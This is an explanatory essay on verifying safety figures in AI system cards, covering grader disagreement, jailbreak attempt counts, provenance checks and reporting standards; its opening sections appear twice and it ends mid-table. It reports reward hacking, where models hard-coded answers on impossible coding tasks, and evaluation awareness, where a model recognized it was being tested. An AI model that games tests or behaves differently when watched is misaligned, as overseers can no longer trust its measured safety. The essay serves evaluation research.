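# Machine-checkable provenance for safety numbers in AI model and system cards

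## What a safety number claims and four ways to check it

When an AI laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card or model report) describing the tests it ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it added. Much of the evidence in a system card consists of safety numbers, which are quantitative results about the model's risk, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests or how well it does on a test of hacking skill. Outsiders mostly have to take these numbers on trust. Machine-checkable provenance is a proposed remedy in which each number would come with a record of who produced it and from which model, test, settings and outputs, in a form that a computer can check.

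A typical safety claim, invented here as an example, is "the model complied with 3% of harmful requests." To interpret that figure, a reader has to know which model the laboratory tested, which requests it sent, how many attempts it made at each, who graded the answers, and what it left out. Some of these choices can change the figure by more than its own size.

### What the 3% leaves open

A model's name doesn't fully specify what was tested. The laboratory may have tested an early version, or the final one with different hidden instructions or with its safety filters switched off. The score can also depend on the harness, the software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general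 knowledge, because of differences in the harness. If the model works as an agent, it also has a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control code around it, and a result under one scaffold may not hold under another.

The requests also need checking, because those labelled "harmful" may be poorly labelled. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 prompts written for an earlier study to violate AI providers' usage policies. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly fine. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without doing anything wrong.

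The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer what it should refuse. One succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. But the first had 392 tries at each request, and counted as a success if the most promising answer passed the grader, while the second had one try. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The earlier study had reported 31%, using a single try and a different grader.

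The grader is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight automatic graders from published papers on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while the researcher who read the answers by hand got 5.0%. The rate also depends on the cutoff. For one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 and up gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A reported 3% could therefore come from strict grading of one model or lenient grading of a quite different one.

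Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found wider gaps in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, which separated the prompts and scorers of five safety benchmarks and tested every combination on 13 open models. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because the sample was small. The models were also small, so the gap may be a different size in the systems that leading laboratories sell. I expect the problem to remain, since it comes from the scorers.

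## What a safety number claims and four ways to check it

When an AI laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or model report) that describes the tests it ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it added. Much of the evidence in a system card is safety numbers, which are quantitative results about a model's risk, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests or how well it does on a test of hacking skill. Outsiders mostly have to take these numbers on trust. Machine-checkable provenance is a proposed remedy in which each number would come with a computer-checkable record of who produced it and which model, test, settings and outputs it came from.

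A typical line in a system card might read, "the model complied with 3% of harmful requests." To interpret that figure, a reader has to know which model the laboratory tested, which requests it sent, how many attempts it made at each, who graded the answers, and what it left out. Some of these choices can change the figure by more than 3 percentage points.

### What the 3% leaves open

A model's name doesn't identify exactly what was tested. The laboratory may have tested an early version, or the final one with different hidden instructions or with its safety filters switched off. The score also depends on the harness, the software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Two harnesses can produce different scores for the same model on the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published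 scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because the harnesses differed. If the model works as an agent, it also has a scaffold, which is the tools, prompts and control code wrapped around it, and a result under one scaffold may not hold under another.

The requests also need checking, because some that are labeled "harmful" may not be. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate AI providers' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly fine. A model that answers acceptable prompts like these gets a worse score without doing anything wrong.

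The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The first succeeded on 89% of requests and the second on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. The first counted as successful on a request if the most promising of its answers passed the grader. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The earlier study had reported 31%, with a single try and a different grader.

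The grader is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic graders from published papers on identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3, one grader gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while one researcher's hand labels gave 5.0%. The cutoff also changes the result. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 and up as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

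Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found wider gaps in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They split five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers and tried every combination on 13 open models. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The models were fairly small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the systems that leading laboratories sell. The problem comes from the scorers, so it probably affects those systems too.

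A judge's mistakes affect the published figure, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then *t*α + *f*(1 − α). If α is zero and *f* is 3%, the expected reported rate is 3%, even though the model never complied. Overestimates seem to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge models with 6,442 human-verified samples and concludes that reported attack success rates are often severely inflated.

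What the laboratory left out is the hardest of the five to see. It may have run six tests and published four, or dropped the requests on which the harness crashed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they covered various kinds of context. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on matters such as how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. That last item bears on whether a result is first-party (reported by the model's own developer) or third-party (reported by someone else).

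### From model cards to verifiable claims

The system card descends from the much shorter model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each model with a record of one or two pages. Its nine sections covered the model's version, intended use, metrics, decision thresholds and evaluation data, among other things. They worried mainly about uneven error, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women, so they wanted results for separate groups as well as overall. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

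Model cards became widely used, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers 32,000 of them. The format fits today's general-purpose models less well. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original template doesn't prescribe how to link each result to its benchmark, prompts and metric, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)." They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could formalize cards enough to prevent misleading results.

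The wider aim of closing that gap goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by a large group from laboratories, universities and research institutes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" cannot meet this standard. A safety number should be among the easier claims to verify. The report's proposed tools included outside audits, secure hardware and audit trails, which are traceable logs of how people built, tested and ran a system, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It also warned that some important claims can't be verified.

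### Four checks

A run log is the file in which a test harness records the settings, prompts, outputs and scores during a test. A metric definition is the exact rule for calculating the published number from those outputs. A claim record is a structured file that links one published number to its metric definition, run log, model and test environment. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a code for a given file that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key.

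An outsider can use these to check the 3% line in four ways, each stronger than the last but requiring more resources. Each has precedents, but no existing standard combines all four.

*Completeness* means that the required fields are present. For the 3% line, these would include the model version, the set of requests, the number of attempts, the judge and its cutoff, and any items the laboratory excluded. Checking this takes almost no effort with a validator, a program that tests a claim record against fixed rules and reports each failure. Every Eval Ever, the shared repository of results that Batzner and colleagues describe, already runs one on every submission, though it requires few fields so that it can accept older results.

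Even this modest check would flag most public results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public reporting and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers' had none. But a full set of fields shows only that the documentation is adequate, because a developer could fill every field with invented values and still pass.

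*Recomputation* tests whether the raw outputs produce the reported number. The checker applies the metric definition to the run log and compares the result with the card. Reusing the logged grades tests only the arithmetic, while rerunning the judge on the stored answers also tests the grading.

Recomputing a published number can reveal an error. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users would meet harmful content by multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For violence and extremism, it lists a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 0.0079 and a result of about 0.0115, but the product is about 0.0015. Using the prevalence listed for sexual content, 0.0593, gives the printed result, and using the prevalence for violence and extremism gives the result printed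 for sexual content. Readers can find the error because the paper includes the inputs and the formula, but they would need the underlying data to tell whether the prevalences or the results are in the wrong rows.

Most attack success rates can't even be recomputed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the rate ambiguously and release code that doesn't compute it. They ran new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. The main burden of recomputation is therefore keeping detailed logs and letting someone see them, which is awkward when some of the logged answers are dangerous.

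*Authenticity* means that the logged answers are the unaltered outputs of the stated model. If a laboratory deleted twenty embarrassing answers before counting, the arithmetic would still be correct. If the harness hashes the run log as soon as the test ends, and the laboratory signs and publishes the hash, a checker can detect any later deletion because the shortened file won't match the hash. The hash can't reveal tampering before the signature or show that the model named in the log wrote the answers. To verify which model wrote them, the checker needs an attestation, a signed statement that a given program produced a given output from a given input. The attestation has to come from something the laboratory can't secretly control, such as secure hardware or an outside auditor.

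Checking a number is harder when the company is determined to cheat. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a later proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. These levels apply to whole companies, and a single number is easier to check. Even so, a company could publish an authentic log of the best of ten runs and never mention the other nine.

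A *re-run* repeats the test to see whether the result is similar. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the checker shouldn't expect an exact match and should set an acceptable margin beforehand. Brundage and colleagues distinguished in 2020 between repeatability, where the same starting conditions give the same result, and a broader reproducibility, where a finding carries over to other settings. A re-run checks repeatability. It is the strongest of the four checks, because an invented result is unlikely to pass it. It is also usually the most expensive, because the checker needs the same model version, requests and judge, and has to pay for the computing.

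Reuel and colleagues examined 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, and 98.2% had results from only one party. In the 181 cases where they could compare different organizations' scores on the same metric, 52% differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance or different settings, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise.

The four checks don't strictly build on one another. An outsider can re-run a test without seeing the original log, and a re-run can fail to reproduce the result in an authentic log because the developer has since changed the model.

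### What lies beyond all four

Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive claims, about what happened in a particular test, from evaluative ones, such as that one system is safer than another. The four checks apply to descriptive claims. To show how much the two kinds can differ, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus." That definition is precise, and a laboratory could publish a hibiscus rate with every field complete, correct sums, a signed log and a successful re-run, but readers would learn nothing about safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure.

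In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 81 AI models' results on HarmBench, a well-known set of 400 test items. If the HarmBench score measured only a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, a statistical model with one trait should predict which items each AI model passes. A statistical model with three traits did better, with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the items, so an AI model could raise its score by refusing more of them without becoming more careful about weapons.

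Even if the test measures the right thing, somebody still has to argue from the number to a conclusion about safety, and the same number can support very different conclusions. In the calculation by Yu and colleagues, every category has a refusal rate above 80%, but the estimated exposure is about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content and around 1 in 100 for the worst category, whichever way one corrects the swapped rows. A compliance rate also doesn't show how bad the worst answers were. A rate of 3% might be tolerable for rude jokes but alarming for instructions on making a pathogen.

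Older safety-critical industries handle this step with an assurance case, a documented argument that leads from evidence to a top-level claim, such as that a nuclear power plant is safe. Brundage and colleagues drew on that practice in 2020, using a form that separates claims, arguments and evidence. In that form, a fully checked 3% is evidence. The argument that 3% is low enough for these requests and users must be defended separately, and in regulated industries a safety certificate may depend on whether the regulator accepts the argument.

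## How laboratories report safety results in system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards of one or two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is more than 200 pages. It reports results in seven areas, including hacking, biological weapons and model welfare, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. OpenAI publishes its cards as small websites. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate pages for biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement tests, for safeguards and for corrections. Even a long card can omit information that a reader needs to interpret a particular number.

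### Following one number

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has a table showing how often several models avoided producing content that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship at the time, scored 0.708 for gore, so about 29% of its answers in that category broke the policy on graphic content.

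| Detail | What OpenAI gives with the gore score |
|---|---|
| Tested version | The name "gpt-5.6-sol", with no date or snapshot |
| Requests | Conversations representing hard cases from real use, with no count and no text |
| Attempts per request | Not stated |
| Grader | Not named |
| Uncertainty | None |
| Safeguards | System-level safeguards off |
| Raw outputs | No link |
| Corrections | A warning that older models' scores may differ from those first published |

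Readers can estimate the sample size from the scores. The smallest number of conversations that could produce the gore scores of all seven models in the table is 65 (Sol's 0.708, for instance, is 46 out of 65). If OpenAI used 65 conversations and ran each one once, the 95% confidence interval for Sol's score is roughly 59% to 80%. Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.800, so Sol's decline would be a difference of six conversations. By the same method, the extremism scores fit a set of 53 conversations, and Sol's improvement on GPT-5.5, from 0.925 to 0.962, would be a difference of two. Readers shouldn't have to infer sample sizes from the decimals, and OpenAI could report them in one more column.

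Safety scores from different OpenAI system cards are hard to compare. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, so the same model name can have different scores in different cards. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from outside a card's table generally aren't comparable with those in it. An outsider therefore can't build a reliable trend by collecting the published numbers.

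Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts how often the model's replies will violate its policies. These forecasts are easier to interpret, and OpenAI can compare them with real traffic after the release. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the new replies automatically. From the results, it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate the harassment policy. To estimate the method's error, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

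OpenAI also names its statistical test here and says it didn't correct for testing many categories at once. At its significance level of 0.1, about one comparison in ten could look like a real change when nothing had changed. The two statistically significant changes were a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in bad mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%.

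OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it couldn't fairly assess their accuracy in this card because it had since changed its simulation software too much. A saved copy of the old software and its settings might have made a fair comparison possible.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports." They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published the first version in August 2025 with a three-page template for developers to fill in.

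Version 1 of the standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks about skills that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues started there because national security and law enforcement specialists have long studied this kind of misuse, and there seems to be more agreement about which AI capabilities would be alarming here than in many other areas. They chose benchmarks because they are common in system cards and work differently from other tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a task. They think extending the standard to hacking or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward.

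| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test bears on, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading rules, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
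| Model performance | 3 | Averages or maximums, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers recruited and motivated those people, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

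These add up to 28, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a typical test. For example, the grading criteria differ depending on whether people or a model graded the test, and a test without a human baseline has its own pair of criteria.

Each criterion has a list of minimum elements and a longer list for full credit. A report partially satisfies the criterion if it contains all the minimum elements, and satisfies it if it also contains all or most of the others. The interpretation criteria can apply once to the whole report, and the rest apply to each test separately. If a developer leaves out a detail because publishing it could help an attacker, the detail still counts as reported if the developer shows it to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

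STREAM is a much more detailed version of the completeness check, but a validator could apply only part of it. A program can check whether a report gives a number for sample size, but it can't easily judge whether the report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail," as one criterion requires. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a bad test.

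The criteria don't cover the other three checks either. None of the 28 requires the complete raw outputs, so a report could meet them all without letting outsiders recompute a single score. None covers tests that a developer ran and chose not to mention. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the model version, scaffold or test itself may be private.

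### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so they provide a baseline for reporting without it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about their ChemBio tests to be worth scoring.

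Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher initially scored the Gemini report, for lack of time. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. All three had helped write STREAM. They concede that reasonable people could score some items differently.

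The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test of fixing problems in laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partially satisfied 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best-documented test 5 of 19.

The reports had different gaps, though. A report combining the best treatment of each criterion from the three would at least partially satisfy 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfy eight. A developer could therefore have improved its report a good deal just by adopting its competitors' reporting practices.

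No report even partially satisfied any of the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. On the last, OpenAI used thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't state how results on several tests would combine to change its overall judgment.

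Reed and colleagues give three examples of how missing details can mislead. In one, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests and showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the new model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison makes the results much more worrying, although the experts had taken a harder version of at least one of the six tests.

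A harder version of a test also showed an improvement that did not appear in OpenAI's o3 report. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has questions about problems in virology laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. It later tested both models that way, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but most readers wouldn't have known that it could hide an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference at the time.

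Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It described the test so generally that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just looking up facts. One sample question, with the name of the pathogen removed if necessary, would have made this clear.

### Changes in the 2026 cards

The newer cards are clearer about which safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic offers its top model in two configurations, Fable and Mythos, which share identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable has the stronger safeguards. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic states which configuration it used for each evaluation and says it tested the final snapshot unless otherwise specified. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the next version, describes the same arrangement.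 The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

The labels still aren't precise enough for a claim record. The 5.1 card describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. That difference could change the result of a question about dangerous biology a lot.

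A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on which variant is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the nonprofit's tests of several variants of OpenAI's model, which shared the same underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but had different safeguards. One test measured whether an agent would help a user get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%, again with the filters off. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

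"GPT-6.2 Astra, biology filters off" could therefore refer to a refusal rate of 2.1% or 100%, and even naming the checkpoint wouldn't have shown which one was meant. The episode is also a good argument for outside testing. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, and the problem was fixed before the public release on November 17.

SecureBio reports that the variant with the filters off scored about 61% on the VCT. It presumably used its own harder format, in which o3 got 44%, so the result is probably not comparable with the 59% in the o3 report of April 2025. Comparing the two would make it seem that models had barely improved in a year and a half. The table combines SecureBio's result with what Reed and colleagues found about the three 2025 reports.

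| Report | Version of the VCT | Expert score shown | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | Early question set, one correct answer | Yes | No labeled interval |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Multiple correct answers | Yes | No labeled interval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Early question set, one correct answer | No | Labeled interval |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Full question set with images, refusals excluded | Yes, 21.6% | At least 10 runs |

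Excluding refusals also affects the score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 49 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 49% if refusals count as wrong and 61% if they are excluded. SecureBio's choice to exclude them is reasonable for a test of what the model knows, and SecureBio points out that the score doesn't describe how much help an ordinary user could get. SecureBio also reviewed its assessment against AEF-1, a separate standard for transparency in outside evaluations.

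OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This helps show whether the model learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the ones it was trained on.

In the same card, OpenAI plots the defense's success rate against the number of attempts at a jailbreak, and counts the defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of those attempts. This sensible method would have prevented the mismatch in attempts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, because readers can compare two models at the same number of attempts, provided that the attackers are the same.

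Developers now also publish corrections. On September 22, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the original tests with a misconfiguration. The original scores had been public for 19 days.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and the next day removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting at which the model had done best on one test. These mistakes are small, but they concern details that a claim record would hold. If the harness had written the model's name and settings to a file, and the plotting software had read them from it, nobody would have had to type them in.

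The change logs are in ordinary prose, so a program that had stored the old HealthBench scores wouldn't replace them. A log in a fixed format that gave each number's identifier, old value and new value would let the program update them.

Some newer measurements are harder to interpret than a refusal rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognized it was being tested, in 43% of its test transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, examines how Anthropic got this number. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge rated the evidence from 1 to 10. The 43% counts only transcripts rated 6 or higher, which meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

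The model may have recognized more than 43% of the tests, because ratings from 2 to 5 include cases where it knew it was being tested but that awareness wasn't connected to anything it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%, so the problem seems to be growing. The critic mainly complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the other safety numbers in the card.

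### Model cards beyond the leading laboratories

Most model cards come from smaller developers, who post them with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. *From Claims to Compliance*, a study by Mahule, was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models on a shared set of benchmarks. Mahule rated how well the available evidence supported each claim on a three-point scale aligned with policy guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

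Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Mahule estimated the uncertainty in the 38.1% figure by repeatedly resampling the claims, and got a range of 33.5% to 42.8%. Safety claims were the least verifiable, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The gap for safety claims is less certain. The two percentages are consistent with a sample of 57 safety claims, though the sample could be larger. If there were 57, chance alone could move the 26.3% by about 11 points either way. The sample also didn't include the leading laboratories' system cards, so the result can't be applied to the cards for Claude or GPT. Those cards contain far more evidence but also make many more claims, so the share that is well supported could be higher or lower.

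### Why the results are supposed to imply safety

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies don't explain in their reports why the test results imply that their models are safe. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or outperformed human experts on six tests of dangerous knowledge, which suggests that it could be dangerous. There may be a good counterargument, such as that answering questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, but the developer has to make it and say what score would refute it.

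The complaint still applies to at least some of the 2026 cards. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that it isn't clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

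A developer that publishes a threshold can still explain away a result that crosses it. For the 5.1 card, Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos with no safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart, and because the people being manipulated were simulated. Those are decent reasons, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result. The reasons would be more convincing if Anthropic had listed the test's weaknesses before seeing the score.

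Developers also have reasons to say less. A detailed account of a biological test might help someone misuse a model or draw attention to a dangerous idea, and details of elicitation might help attackers or competitors. Publishing test questions can spoil a test because later models may train on them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test for which OpenAI gathered 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results are private, the model can't have memorized them, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

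Reed et al. accept these concerns but think developers can work around most of them. In an earlier study of biological threats, OpenAI published sample questions with the sensitive parts removed. A single sample also reveals little of a private test. For the most sensitive details, Reed et al. and McCaslin et al. both recommend letting an independent party check the full version and publish a statement. The evaluation nonprofit METR already does something similar when it reviews companies' risk reports.

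They also sympathize with developers who prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule, since the science is young. As a compromise, they suggest that developers publish in advance a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to change their minds. If Google DeepMind had done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers would at least have known whether the company considered matching human experts a warning sign.

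Lack of time is the weaker excuse for missing details, because many of them take minutes to add. The number of questions in a public benchmark and the scores of human experts are often in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the developer only has to copy them. A careful argument takes longer to write, and developers may not have the time, because several teams often work on a card under intense pressure before a release.

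## What disputes over published scores turned on

Time pressure leads developers to omit details from system cards, and it probably contributes to wrong numbers too. The best-documented disputes concern capability scores, such as results on mathematics tests, because rivals and outside testers care about them and can often repeat the tests. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory can repeat its private safety tests, so errors in safety numbers tend to surface only when the developer corrects them. The same faults can affect both kinds of number.

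### Claude 4's reward-hacking rate

Reward hacking means meeting a task's literal requirements with a trick, such as writing code that prints the answers a test expects. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported how often the models did this on coding tasks that it had made impossible, for example by planting a bug in the test. A well-behaved model should report that the task can't be done. Anthropic ran the tasks both with minimal instructions and with a prompt that told the model not to hard-code answers and to say so if the task was unreasonable.

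With that prompt, Opus 4's hacking rate was 5%. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gave the rate as 19%, and Anthropic put the new figure in a revised version of the original card.

| Model | Original: no prompt | Original: with prompt | Corrected: no prompt | Corrected: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
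| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

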